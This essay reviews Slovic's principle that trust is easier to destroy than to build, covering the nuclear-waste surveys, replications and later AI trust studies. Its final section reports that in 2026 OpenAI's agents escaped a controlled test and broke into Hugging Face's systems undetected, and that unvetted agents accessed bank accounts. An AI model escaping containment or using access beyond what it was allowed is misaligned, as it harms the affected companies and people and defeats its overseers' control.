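# Slovic's Trust-Asymmetry Principle and Public Trust in AI After Failures

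## What did Slovic claim in 1993, and what was his evidence?

The asymmetry principle is the claim that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Paul Slovic, an American psychologist who studies how people judge danger, set it out in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), an article that draws its examples mainly from nuclear power and radioactive waste. The principle concerns trust in risk managers, meaning the companies, agencies and officials responsible for keeping a hazard under control. Most people cannot inspect a reactor or an artificial intelligence (AI) system themselves, so their view of the danger depends heavily on their view of whoever is in charge. If Slovic was right, a single failure may leave a risk manager distrusted for a very long time.

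Slovic wrote that trust "is typically created rather slowly, but it can be destroyed in an instant". People often conflate two claims in that sentence. The weighting claim is that a bad event lowers trust more than a comparable good event raises it. The recovery claim is that lost trust returns slowly or never. Either could be true without the other. Residents might react furiously to a leak at the local plant and forget about it by the next summer, or they might react mildly at first and stay slightly wary for thirty years.

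Slovic's data bear on the weighting claim. For the recovery claim, he had an argument and some examples. In one example, from Slovic, Flynn and Layman's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (1991), a bookkeeper embezzles once, and the employer concludes that the bookkeeper is a thief. If the bookkeeper later passes up a chance to steal, that does little to change the employer's mind, and Slovic and his colleagues guess that a hundred honest acts would not do much more.

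### The quarrel over nuclear waste

Slovic observed that industrial countries had put enormous effort into making life safer and healthier, yet much of the public had become more worried about risk. He attributed this to distrust, whereas technical specialists tended to blame ignorance or irrationality. He saw the distrust as a side effect of American participatory democracy that technological and social changes had amplified.

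Slovic drew on the example of nuclear waste. In 1982 Congress passed a law to bury the country's spent reactor fuel, and in 1987 it named Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only candidate site. By 1991 political opposition had almost halted the Department of Energy's programme, although most technical specialists thought deep burial was safe. Slovic and colleagues described a telephone survey of more than 2,500 people from the autumn of 1989. The median respondent wanted to live at least 200 miles from a waste repository, twice the distance for a chemical landfill. In the national sample, 68.1% disagreed that the department could be trusted to disclose accidents promptly and fully. The researchers also collected 10,000 word associations to the idea of an underground repository, of which 37 were "safe".

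These surveys were the closest thing Slovic had to field evidence on whether trust recovers. In November 1989 the department admitted that it was dissatisfied with its own technical work on Yucca Mountain and promised to start over under outside scrutiny. Trust fell further between 1989 and 1991, and the share of Nevadans who would vote against the repository rose from 69.4% to 80.2%. Slovic and colleagues called it naive of the department to hope that reorganisation and promises would win back confidence.

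It is a weak test, though. Nevada and the department were suing each other during those months, and there was news of large past releases of radiation from the Hanford weapons plant. The department had also mishandled military waste for decades, and the cleanup was projected to cost more than $150 billion. Trustworthiness, meaning whether an actor deserves trust, is separate from whether people trust it, and here the public may have judged the record correctly. The deadlock has lasted, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites in the United States* (2026), the country still has no permanent repository and keeps its waste at 80 sites. But the deadlock doesn't show how quickly people would forgive an agency that had really reformed.

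### Why bad news might win

Slovic gave four reasons for the asymmetry: bad events are more visible than good ones, they carry more weight once people notice them, people find the sources of bad news more believable, and distrust reinforces itself.

Slovic argued that bad events are more visible than good ones, using a single day at a nuclear plant as his example. An accident or a lie is a definite incident with a date, but a day of safe operation is hardly an event at all, so people don't notice it and can't give it weight. Slovic asked how many good events one should count in such a day.

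The press may widen this gap. Slovic based this point on a natural comparison by Koren and Klein (1991), in *Bias Against Negative Studies in Newspaper Reports of Medical Research*. On 20 March 1991 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* printed two studies of radiation and cancer back to back. One found more leukaemia among white men who worked at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory, and the other found no extra cancer among people living near nuclear facilities. Koren and Klein searched 168 North American daily newspapers for the following week and found 19 reports. Nine covered only the bad news, ten covered both studies, and none covered only the good news. The reports that covered both gave the bad news more space, an average of 354 words against 192, and covered it better by the researchers' quality score.

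That is one pair of studies in one week. The good news was also a null result, and editors may find null results dull on any subject. A larger study of medical journalism, which the University of Bristol described in 2002, found a similar pattern. Good and bad findings were equally likely to go out in press releases, but newspapers were more likely to report the bad ones.

Freudenburg, Coleman and colleagues (1996), in *Media Coverage of Hazard Events*, challenged the related belief that the media exaggerate risks. In a systematic sample of 128 hazard events, only objective facts such as casualties and damage significantly affected how much coverage an event got. The researchers also compared the published stories with bare factual summaries of the same events. The stories were on balance less emotional than the summaries, even for nuclear and toxic hazards, and tended to leave the impression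 that the authorities were acting responsibly. These findings are a good reason to doubt that reporters whip up fear. They are weaker evidence against Slovic's point about visibility, because the sample included only hazard events. Even when accidents are reported soberly, they can be more visible than safe days if the safe days go unreported.

### The experiment with 103 students

Slovic's evidence that bad events affect trust more than good ones came from an experiment. He and three colleagues gave 103 college students 45 imaginary news events about a nuclear power plant, 26 good and 19 bad. The students said whether each event would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, then rated the strength of the effect from 1 to 7.

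Some of the events came in matched pairs. In one, a report found the health of people near the plant to be better than average for the region; in its twin, worse than average. Half the students (50.0%) rated the bad report 6 or 7, and 18.3% gave the good report a rating that high. The strongest good event of all was the creation of a local board with legal power to close the plant. It reached 38.4%, still well short of the bad health report. (Slovic drew conclusions from this about sharing power with the public, which belong with the question of restoring trust.)

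How big the asymmetry looks depends a great deal on how one measures it. Here are the two health reports on three measures, with the average over all 45 events underneath:

| Measure | Bad news | Good news | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health reports: ratings of 7 only | 24.0% | 2.2% | about 11 to 1 |
| Health reports: ratings of 6 or 7 | 50.0% | 18.3% | about 2.7 to 1 |
| Health reports: mean rating | about 5.2 | about 3.5 | about 1.5 to 1 |
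| All 45 events: mean change in trust | 4.73 | 3.07 | about 1.5 to 1 |

The first three rows describe the same answers from the same students. Counting only the most extreme ratings exaggerates any difference, because a moderate shift across all the answers can multiply the number at the far end. The last row comes from White and Eiser's (2005) reanalysis of Slovic's data in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, report the means and point out that Slovic's article had given only the share of students who chose the extreme categories. The asymmetry remains when all the ratings are counted, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. But "half as much again" is a fairer summary of these data than "eleven times", and a difference of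 that size falls well short of showing that trust is destroyed in an instant.

The effects of individual events also varied widely around the averages, as Eiser and White stress. Falsified records and drunken employees greatly reduced trust in the managers. A serious accident that the staff brought under control reduced it comparatively little, and less than a cover-up or a lie to the government did. Among the good events, careful training and a quick response to signs of trouble ranked near the top, while a clean record over the past year ranked near the bottom. The students evidently considered what an event revealed about the managers, not only whether it was good or bad.

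The experiment supports a moderate weighting claim among American college students who imagined news about an industry that many people already feared. Later researchers have varied the industry, people's prior attitudes toward the hazard or its managers, and the kind of news, with mixed support for Slovic. The experiment did not test the recovery claim. The students answered in one sitting, so their answers can't show whether trust returns after it has been lost.

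### Belief in bad news, and distrust that feeds itself

Slovic based his argument about credibility on what he called intuitive toxicology, the study of how ordinary people reason about chemicals. He and fellow researchers had asked the public and professional toxicologists whether animal experiments are a good guide to human health. For example, in a Canadian survey in this series, *Intuitive Toxicology II* (1995), members of the public had little confidence in animal studies in general, but great confidence in those that had found a chemical to cause cancer. Many of the toxicologists did not make that exception. This fits negativity bias, the tendency to notice, believe and weigh bad information more than good. It could also be ordinary caution, since ignoring a true warning about cancer usually does more harm than heeding a false one. The question was also about whether a kind of study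 is valid, not whether people believe a company's critics over the company.

Slovic argued that distrust reinforces itself in two ways. People avoid those they distrust, so they never see conduct that might change their minds. They also interpret new events in light of what they already believe. Slovic's example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted. People who trusted the nuclear industry saw the accident as a success for layered safety systems, which had shut the plant down and contained most of the radiation. People who distrusted the industry saw operators who did not understand what was going wrong, and believed only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

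Three Mile Island is a good example, but it fits poorly with the rest of Slovic's theory. If people who already felt trust could be reassured by a partial meltdown, then trust also reinforces itself, and a bad event need not destroy it. The example illustrates that prior attitudes resist change in both directions. This supports the claim that trust is hard to recover once people have become distrustful, but it weakens the claim that one mishap is enough to make them distrustful.

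When Slovic and colleagues wrote in 1991 that research had confirmed the folk wisdom about lost trust, they cited a single study, by the psychologists Myron Rothbart and Bernadette Park (1986). Rothbart and Park had people judge 150 character traits, asking, among other things, how many instances of behaviour it would take to establish that a person had a trait and how many to rule it out. Participants judged favourable traits such as honesty hard to acquire and easy to lose, and unfavourable traits the reverse. Only 10 or 11 people supplied each kind of judgement, as Sanbonmatsu, Adams and White (2022) note in *Perceived changes in trait attributions to others and the self*. More importantly, Rothbart and Park asked for estimates of how much evidence one would need, and did not follow anyone whose trust had collapsed.

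The pattern also depends on the trait. Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone (2007), in *The confirmability and disconfirmability of trait concepts revisited*, found it strong for warmth traits and much weaker or absent for competence traits. The embezzling bookkeeper showed bad character, while a plant manager who misjudges the life of a valve shows a lack of skill, and it isn't obvious that the same rule should apply to both.

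### When the asymmetry is rational

Sanbonmatsu and colleagues trace the pattern to how common different kinds of behaviour are. Nearly everyone, including dishonest people, behaves honestly most of the time, so one more honest act does little to show whether someone is honest. A theft is much stronger evidence. Psychologists use the term diagnosticity for how well a piece of information separates a trustworthy actor from an untrustworthy one. If bad events are more diagnostic than good ones, a sensible, unbiased person will give them more weight.

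An illustration with invented numbers makes the point. Suppose that there are two kinds of plant operator. Good ones have an accident in 1 year of 1,000 and bad ones in 1 year of 100. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an operator is good change after each year by a factor equal to the chance of that year's outcome under a good operator, divided by its chance under a bad one. For a year with an accident the factor is 0.001/0.01, so the odds fall to a tenth of what they were. For a clean year it is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. The number of clean years, *n*, needed to undo one accident is the solution of

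1.00909^*n* = 10, which gives *n* = ln 10 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 254.

An observer who starts at 50% confidence drops to about 9% after an accident, but gains only about a quarter of a percentage point from a year without one. Both of Slovic's claims therefore hold, in extreme form, even for someone who reasons without error. But this observer's trust does not fall on average over time, because accidents are so rare that the small gains from accident-free years, weighted by the chance of each outcome, exactly balance the occasional large loss. A system that steadily destroys trust, as Slovic thought modern society did, requires a further assumption, such as that people hear about every accident and never count the accident-free years.

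Some of the students' answers look reasonable in this light. The two health reports are similarly worded, but they are not equally strong evidence. A badly run plant can make its neighbours ill, but even the best-run plant cannot make them healthier than they would have been without it. Worse-than-average health may therefore be a sign of bad management, while better-than-average health shows very little about how the plant is run.

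The same arithmetic gives a much milder result when failures are common. Suppose that good systems fail on 5% of tasks and bad ones on 20%. A failure then divides the odds that the system is good by 4, and each success multiplies them by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. About eight successes offset one failure, and a daily user might see that many in a morning.

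## Has the asymmetry held up in later studies?

Slovic's students imagined news about nuclear power, an industry that many people already feared, so their answers have two possible explanations. People may give more weight to bad news whoever it concerns, or they may give more weight to any news that agrees with what they already think, which psychologists call confirmatory bias. Both would produce the same result among people who dislike an industry. To tell them apart, researchers had to study hazards that people view favorably, or samples with divided opinions.

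### Food colouring and modified crops

The first follow-up studies supported Slovic. In three studies reported in *Better Negative than Positive?*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001) found that people trusted research pointing to a health danger, for example from a food colouring, more than research pointing to little or none, however credible the source was. Their confidence also rose with the size of the danger. This fits Slovic's argument that people find bad news more believable. But the experiments measured belief in the research and how dangerous people then thought the hazard was, and someone can become more worried about a food colouring without thinking any worse of the company or the regulator.

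Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, came closer to Slovic's own question. They surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified (GM) food, and bad events again affected trust more than good ones. British opinion leaned against GM food, so confirmatory bias could have produced the same result. To check this, they divided the sample by prior attitude. People with clear views for or against GM food interpreted the events to suit those views. Among people in the middle, bad events still had more effect than good ones.

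That middle group is the best evidence that dislike alone doesn't explain why negative events affect trust more than positive ones. It may also matter most when a technology is new and few people have made up their minds about it.

### What people already thought

Other researchers also found that prior attitudes matter a great deal. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys, one about nuclear power and one about the food supply. In both, people who distrusted the industry showed less trust than others, whether the news was bad or good. Those who distrusted nuclear power also judged bad news more informative than good news.

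White, Pahl and colleagues (2003), in *Trust in Risky Messages*, noticed a flaw in the earlier work on food additives. Findings of danger are usually definite results and findings of safety are usually null results, so people might simply prefer definite results. In an experiment with 235 people, they varied the two features separately. People still trusted the worrying messages more, but only those with negative prior attitudes distrusted the reassuring ones. A second experiment, with 252 people, concerned a vitamin, which most people think well of. Participants had more confidence in messages that matched their attitudes, and good news changed their perception of the risk more than bad news did.

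White and Eiser found a similar reversal for trust in managers. They wrote six good and six bad news items and told participants that these came from either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. The bad items had more effect for nuclear power, but the good items had more effect for pharmaceuticals, which participants viewed less negatively.

However, the two industries differ in more than popularity. White and Eiser presented them as a high-risk and a low-risk hazard, and it may be sensible to react more strongly to bad news when the worst case is a meltdown. The GM survey avoids this problem because everyone in it judged the same hazard. Its weakness is that people who oppose GM food may differ from its supporters in many other ways.

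An experiment with 393 student nurses partly avoids both difficulties. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, first created different levels of trust by varying whether managers spoke openly about risks at work. Silence lowered trust more than openness raised it, as Slovic would predict. The nurses then received further news about the risks. Bad news lowered trust among those who already had little of it, and good news raised trust only among those who already had a lot. The experiment therefore showed the asymmetry at the start and confirmatory bias once the nurses had formed a view.

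This result is surprising because simple updating predicts the opposite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good sign triples the odds that a manager is trustworthy and a bad sign divides them by three. Someone who starts at 90% confidence rises to about 96% after the good sign but falls to 75% after the bad one. Someone who starts at 10% rises to 25% or falls to about 4%. Bad news should therefore move the trusting person more, and good news should move the distrustful person more. If people report the reverse, they must be interpreting the news differently, not just starting from different levels of trust. This may be reasonable, since a person who thinks a company lies has good grounds to discount its clean health report.

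It is also unclear whether people oppose a technology because they distrust its managers, or distrust the managers because they oppose the technology. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field, Siegrist (2021) warned that most studies are surveys, which reveal little about cause and effect, and called for experiments to separate the two explanations. Siegrist also concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people.

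### Single events and standing policies

The kind of news also matters. White and Eiser noticed that Slovic's list mixed single events, such as an accident at a plant in another state, with standing policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. They sorted his 45 items into these two types and reanalysed the answers. Then they ran a second study with new items that they had written to fit one type or the other. Eiser and White report the average change in trust in nuclear managers:

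| Study and type of news | Good news | Bad news | Bad ÷ good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's data (maximum 7): events | 2.50 | 5.10 | 2.0 |
| Slovic's data (maximum 7): policies | 3.64 | 4.35 | 1.2 |
| Second study (maximum 3): events | 0.83 | 1.55 | 1.9 |
| Second study (maximum 3): policies | 1.69 | 1.68 | 1.0 |

In the second study, good and bad policies moved trust equally even in an industry that people disliked, and for pharmaceuticals, good policies had more effect than bad ones. But a single good event moved trust only about half as much as a single bad one. So the size of the asymmetry in Slovic's experiment depended partly on how many policies and how many events his list included.

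White and Eiser explain the pattern by diagnosticity. A policy covers many occasions, so people can infer more about a manager from a good policy than from one good day. The test statistics imply that only about 36 people rated the nuclear items in the second study, so the exact match between 1.69 and 1.68 is partly luck, but the larger reanalysis shows the same general pattern. A more serious limitation is that the participants took the policies as facts. A real company has to persuade people that its training is careful, and a distrusted company may fail to do so.

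This distinction may also explain the clearest failure to replicate Slovic. Eitzinger and Wiedemann (2008), in *Trust in the Safety of Tourist Destinations*, asked 640 people online about safety at holiday destinations. The presence of proper safety measures raised trust at least as much as their absence lowered it, and sometimes more. Eitzinger and Wiedemann stressed that tourists, unlike the neighbours of a nuclear plant, choose their risks. Tourists also tend to expect good things of a destination, and safety measures resemble policies more than events. The study therefore differed from Slovic's experiment in three ways, and it is hard to say which removed the asymmetry.

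A more recent experiment replaced ratings of imaginary news with decisions. In *Vulnerability or resilience?*, Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023) had Chinese college students play a trust game. A student could choose a safe payment of 10 yuan to each player, or let a partner divide 30 yuan. The partner, actually a computer, would then either split the money evenly or keep 22 yuan and leave the student with 8. An even split raised students' willingness to rely on the partner next time by an average of 0.40 points on a nine-point scale, while an unfair split lowered it by 1.32. Compared with the safe option, students lost only 2 yuan when the partner was unfair and gained 5 yuan when the partner was fair, so the money can't explain why the unfair choice had more effect. The difference is only borderline statistically significant, though (p = 0.050).

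In a second experiment, with different students, Zhu and colleagues simply told participants that there was an 80% or a 20% chance of an even split. The asymmetry disappeared, with the high figure raising willingness by about 0.7 and the low figure reducing it by about 0.8. They suggest that experiencing betrayal provokes emotions that reading a probability does not. The result also fits White and Eiser's distinction between policies and single events, since a probability, like a policy, covers many choices, while an unfair split is one event.

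### What defenders of the principle can say

Slovic could accept much of this evidence, because he had argued that prior trust affects how people interpret events. He also had in mind an industry that much of the public distrusted. On that reading, the reversals for vitamins and pharmaceuticals limit the principle without refuting it, and the undecided people in Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey show that it applies somewhat beyond distrusted industries.

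On this defence, however, the principle would apply mainly to managers whom people already distrust, so it would no longer be a general law of trust. It would also no longer account for the sudden collapse of existing trust, its most dramatic application, because people who start out trusting a manager discount bad news most readily, as some did after Three Mile Island.

The findings may also differ because researchers have been measuring two different things. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), a Chinese review, describes a theory by Earle, Cvetkovich and Siegrist that distinguishes social trust from confidence. Social trust is resilient and rests on a belief that someone shares one's values, while confidence rests on performance and breaks when performance falls below the standard. The review concludes that Slovic found an asymmetry because he did not separate the two.

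The distinction is useful, but it can easily become circular. If researchers classify the trust only after seeing whether it survived, the theory can explain any result. The distinction is also hard to reconcile with Slovic's data, in which lies and falsified records did far more damage than an accident that the staff controlled. Trust in someone's values may survive poor performance, but it does not seem to survive evidence that the values were never shared.

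### Does trust come back?

All these experiments test the weighting claim or, at most, measure trust in the minutes after a piece of news. To test the recovery claim, researchers have to measure trust before and after a failure, and preferably go on measuring it for years.

Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and they contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown both to an existing nuclear plant about 16 km away and to any new ones. Eiser and White describe the shift as reliable but modest, and people's attitudes before the accident still strongly predicted their attitudes after it.

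The same people answered twice, so the researchers could see how individuals changed, which they couldn't have done by comparing separate samples. But they measured attitudes to nuclear power rather than trust in its managers. The reactor that failed was also Soviet, so any loss of trust in the local operator would have been spillover, in which one actor's conduct changes trust in another of the same kind. The researchers ran only one survey after the accident, so they couldn't tell whether the change lasted.

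British surveys about biotechnology cover a longer period. James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, compared three rounds of the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey. Britain had several scares over food and GM crops during those years. In March 1996 the government admitted a possible link between mad cow disease and a fatal human brain disease. In 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed laboratory rats, and in 1999 an American study suggested that pollen from GM maize could harm monarch butterflies. In May 2000 it emerged that farmers on up to 600 farms had unknowingly sown unapproved GM oilseed rape.

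Interviewers had asked people which organisations they had confidence in to "tell the truth about modern biotechnology". James and Marks calculated the share who named industry, universities or government. It fell from 40.19% in 1996 to 34.39% in 1999, and then rose to 50.30% in 2002. Both changes took three years, but the rise was nearly three times as large as the fall.

This counts strongly against the idea that lost trust never returns, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each round used a new sample, so nobody knows whether the people who lost confidence were the ones who regained it. There was no comparison group, such as a country without these scares, so a general change in mood could have caused the rise. Press coverage had also become more favourable after 1999. The first survey came in the year of the mad cow announcement, which may have lowered the starting figure. When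 James and Marks looked at industry, universities and government separately, only the fall for government was statistically significant, and the evidence for each of the three rises was weak.

Most of these events were also alarms rather than failures. Mainstream scientific bodies rejected Pusztai's study, and field research did not confirm the danger to butterflies. Trust should be easier to regain after a false alarm than after a real failure. The seed mix-up was a real failure of control, yet confidence was higher two years later.

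James and Marks suggest that knowledge of science weakened the effect, since people who answered more science questions correctly were more likely to trust the managers in every round. But this could explain a change between years only if knowledge also rose. Together, all their explanatory factors accounted for only 7% to 10% of the variation along the dimension that best separated people who trusted the managers from everyone else.

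Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002) followed reactions to the GM controversy over time and found no effect of media reports on trust in regulators (Bearth and Siegrist 2022, *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*). *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, which describes the same research, reports that people saw more risk in GM food as coverage increased and less as it died down, but their view of the benefits stayed lower for at least a year. Perceived risk, perceived benefit and trust can evidently recover at different speeds, so researchers can't use one as a stand-in for another.

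### After Fukushima

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to three reactor meltdowns, was a much harsher test. Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon (2013), in *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures*, compared national surveys taken in Japan and Britain before and after the accident. Trust in nuclear safety and regulation had collapsed in Japan by July 2011, while British attitudes to nuclear power barely changed.

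The contrast suggests that people do not hold every operator responsible for one operator's disaster. It also fits confirmatory bias, because earlier accidents had already damaged Japanese trust, while the British had been more favourable to nuclear power from the start. But the researchers had to use surveys designed for other purposes. The last British survey was online while the earlier ones were face to face, and the Japanese survey came only four months after the accident, too soon to show whether trust would recover. Continued distrust in Japan would also have been reasonable, because two independent investigations concluded that the disaster was man-made, and one of them found that the operator, the government and the regulators had not met basic safety requirements.

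Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, used a better design. They surveyed the same 463 people in Switzerland in the autumn before the accident, immediately after it, and again in October 2011. Acceptance fell. Bearth and Siegrist, reviewing this and related work, attribute the fall more to lower perceived benefits than to higher perceived risk. European politicians were promising clean and affordable alternatives at the time, and people saw less reason to accept a risky source of energy. An industry can therefore lose public support after an accident for reasons that have little to do with trust in its managers.

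*The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* describes how researchers returned, three years after the Fukushima accident, to a part of China they had already surveyed. Perceptions of nuclear risk had recovered to varying degrees, and acceptance had recovered a great deal among the people for whom it had fallen most sharply. Yet opposition to a nuclear plant in people's own city was higher than before Fukushima, and tolerance of further incidents had dropped substantially. If trust behaves the same way, a manager could appear to have regained it and still lose it faster the next time something goes wrong.

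The evidence is thinner for those closest to the disaster. Zabirova, Matsunaga and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage*, surveyed 1,558 former residents of three towns near the plant. Those who trusted official information about the storage facility for contaminated soil and waste tended to be more accepting of the facility and less worried about radiation. Without measurements of the same people's trust in 2010 and 2011, we cannot tell how much of it had returned.

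Long-run surveys of trust in institutions offer a cruder check. Eiser and White argue that if people abandoned an institution after one mistake, trust would soon disappear, since every institution makes mistakes. Bearth and Siegrist found little evidence of a general decline in trust in science and official bodies. They cite a review of international surveys in which trust in government fluctuated without falling steadily. But such averages can hide an agency that never recovered, and they can stay level because new officials replace discredited ones. They give little reason to expect trust to recover in Slovic's example, the Department of Energy, which had neither a fresh start nor a clean record.

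## What happens to trust in AI, its developers and its regulators after a failure?

When an AI system fails, people may lose trust in the system, in the company that built it, or in the public body that should have overseen it. Trust in one can fall without trust in the others falling. Someone may give up on a chatbot after a run of wrong answers without thinking badly of its maker, or use it every day while believing that the company is reckless and that no one in government is overseeing it.

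Even trust in a single system can mean several things. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychology, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish between judging a system trustworthy, being willing to rely on it, and actually relying on it. They describe a study in several countries in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their minds about as much on the advice of either. They also distinguish trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality, which matters after a failure because the students in Slovic's study minded a lie more than a well-handled accident.

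### What users learn from a tool

Everyday tools look like the easiest place to test Slovic's claims, because regular users see them both succeed and fail. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) summarises several earlier experiments in which people who didn't know how well an adviser performed were indifferent between a human and an algorithm. Once they saw the adviser make a mistake, they reduced their reliance on the algorithm more than on the human, unless the algorithm could learn. Everett and colleagues add that trust falls quickly when algorithms make errors, especially on tasks that people consider easy. But these studies compare machines with people, or hard tasks with easy ones, so they don't directly test Slovic's claim that failures affect trust more than successes do.

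Comparing those is harder than it sounds. One simple kind of model for trust in automation keeps a running total of successes, *S*, and another of failures, *F*:

trust = *S* / (*S* + *F*)

Each success adds a fixed weight to *S*, and each failure adds a fixed weight to *F*. The weighting claim holds if the weight for failures is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both totals start at 1, both weights are 1, and a user has seen 18 successes and 2 failures. Trust is then 19/22, or 86.4%. One more success would raise it to 87.0%, while one more failure would lower it to 82.6%. The failure moves trust about six times as far, and the user needs seven successes to make up for it, even though the two weights are equal. This happens because trust was already high and had little room to rise.

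If each failure counts double, trust starts at 79.2%, one more failure lowers it to 73.1%, and it takes eight successes to restore it, compared with seven when failures and successes count equally. So neither a large drop after an error nor a slow recovery proves that people overweight bad news. To test whether they do, researchers have to estimate the weights of successes and failures from ratings that users give after each trial.

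The model also separates Slovic's two claims. If a tool works 90% of the time, trust eventually settles around 90% when successes and failures count equally, and around 82% when failures count double. Giving failures more weight permanently lowers the level that trust reaches, but trust still recovers after each failure.

Results of this kind would be weak evidence about public trust in an AI company. Someone who uses a coding assistant may watch it succeed hundreds of times a week and can check many of its answers. The public sees almost nothing of a company's safety work until that work fails, and usually has to rely on the company's own claims about safety. Because such failures are rare, each one is also stronger evidence than an everyday error.

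### From one system to all the others

Most people hear about AI failures from the news, and often they have never used the system that failed. Longoni and colleagues tested what people then conclude about other systems. They ran 13 preregistered studies (with methods and predictions fixed in advance) with a total of 3,724 participants.

In one of these, a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans read a news article about Britain's Universal Credit benefit system. Half read that a poorly trained algorithm had miscalculated payments and pushed people into hunger and debt. The other half read the same article with a person in place of the algorithm. Participants then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for the state of Arkansas was to miscalculate Social Security benefits. The average rating was 4.81 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the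 person.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to how alike people think AI systems are. In a study of 502 people, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another (5.60) than people doing the same job (4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the extra spillover. In another study, the researchers told some participants that a different contractor had trained each state's algorithm and that the algorithms had little in common. Expected failure fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the figure for a person. It also fell when a human made the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

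Every participant in these comparisons read about a failure, so part of the gap may have existed beforehand. Longoni and colleagues tried to limit this in several studies by telling all participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong. The human version of the Universal Credit story is also a problem, because no single person calculates a whole country's benefits and readers may have treated the story as a freak event.

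It is also unclear how much of this spillover is a mistake. Longoni and colleagues think people overgeneralise, because government agencies build or buy their systems separately. But many AI products now run on models from a few companies, so a flaw in one product may well appear in others.

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied immoral acts instead of errors. Their participants read about an office assistant who either followed standard procedure or deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various harmful things.

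An unnamed assistant's immoral act damaged the reputation of its group, whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. Among 720 people, the rating (higher is worse) rose from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants, and the two increases did not differ by a statistically significant amount. In another experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. When Ezal was an AI, the immoral act raised the rating for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was a human, the rating for humans in general was almost the same after the neutral act (4.05) as after the immoral one (4.15).

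Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. Yet even after the bad act, people thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave badly. People may already have had settled views about humans. They know that some humans sabotage their colleagues' work, so they learn little from one more example. As Manoli and colleagues point out, people have less experience of AIs and less settled views about them, so a single case can reasonably have more effect.

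Neither team compared good acts with bad ones. Longoni and colleagues described only failures, and Manoli and colleagues compared an immoral act with a neutral one. An AI that rescued its colleagues' work might have improved opinions of all AIs just as much. The experiments are therefore good evidence that bad conduct by one AI affects how people see others, but they don't test the weighting claim. They also don't test the recovery claim, since neither team checked weeks later whether the effect had lasted.

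### The companies in 2026

A failure at one AI developer could harm trust in AI systems generally more than trust in rival companies, if findings by Longoni and colleagues carry over to AI developers. In a supplementary study of 299 people, they described the same failure, wrongly calculated unemployment benefits, as the work of an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the chance of a similar failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand.

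A major failure at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, became public in July 2026. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had escaped from a controlled test and that neither company knew at first.

Pandey (2026) later wrote in *AI's four colliding crises* that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, and that unvetted agents were accessing American bank accounts. The news site Axios published the article in November under the headline "AI's trust collapse".

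If the breach caused trust to collapse, people should have answered the same question very differently before and after July. Most of the polls don't allow that comparison. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compiles several of the best American surveys, and the table combines some of them with the Reuters/Ipsos figures.

| Poll | When people answered (2026) | Negative answer | Positive answer |
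|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 55% expect more harm than good | 34% expect more good |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited |
| Reuters/Ipsos | August, then September | 36%, then 39%, see a negative impact on society | 11% in September |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 57% say bad for society | 42% say good |

The table's figures of 52% in June and 57% in October don't show that opinion worsened, because Pew's June poll offered a middle answer, which 37% of people chose, while almost everyone in the October poll chose good or bad. Pew also published its June figures in September, so a reader could easily mistake them for a reaction to the breach.

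Only the Reuters/Ipsos question in the table was asked more than once. The negative share rose by three points between August and September, to its highest level since they began asking in March. Polls of this size each have a margin of error of about three points, and the margin for the difference between two of them is about four, so the rise could be chance. Both polls were taken after the breach, and Reuters does not give the figures for March to July, so the change since before the breach could be larger or smaller than three points.

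Concern had been growing for years. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, with slightly different wording, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. By June 2026, before the public had heard about Hugging Face, the ratio was more than five to one. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reported that month on a Pew survey in which Americans were overwhelmingly negative about AI.

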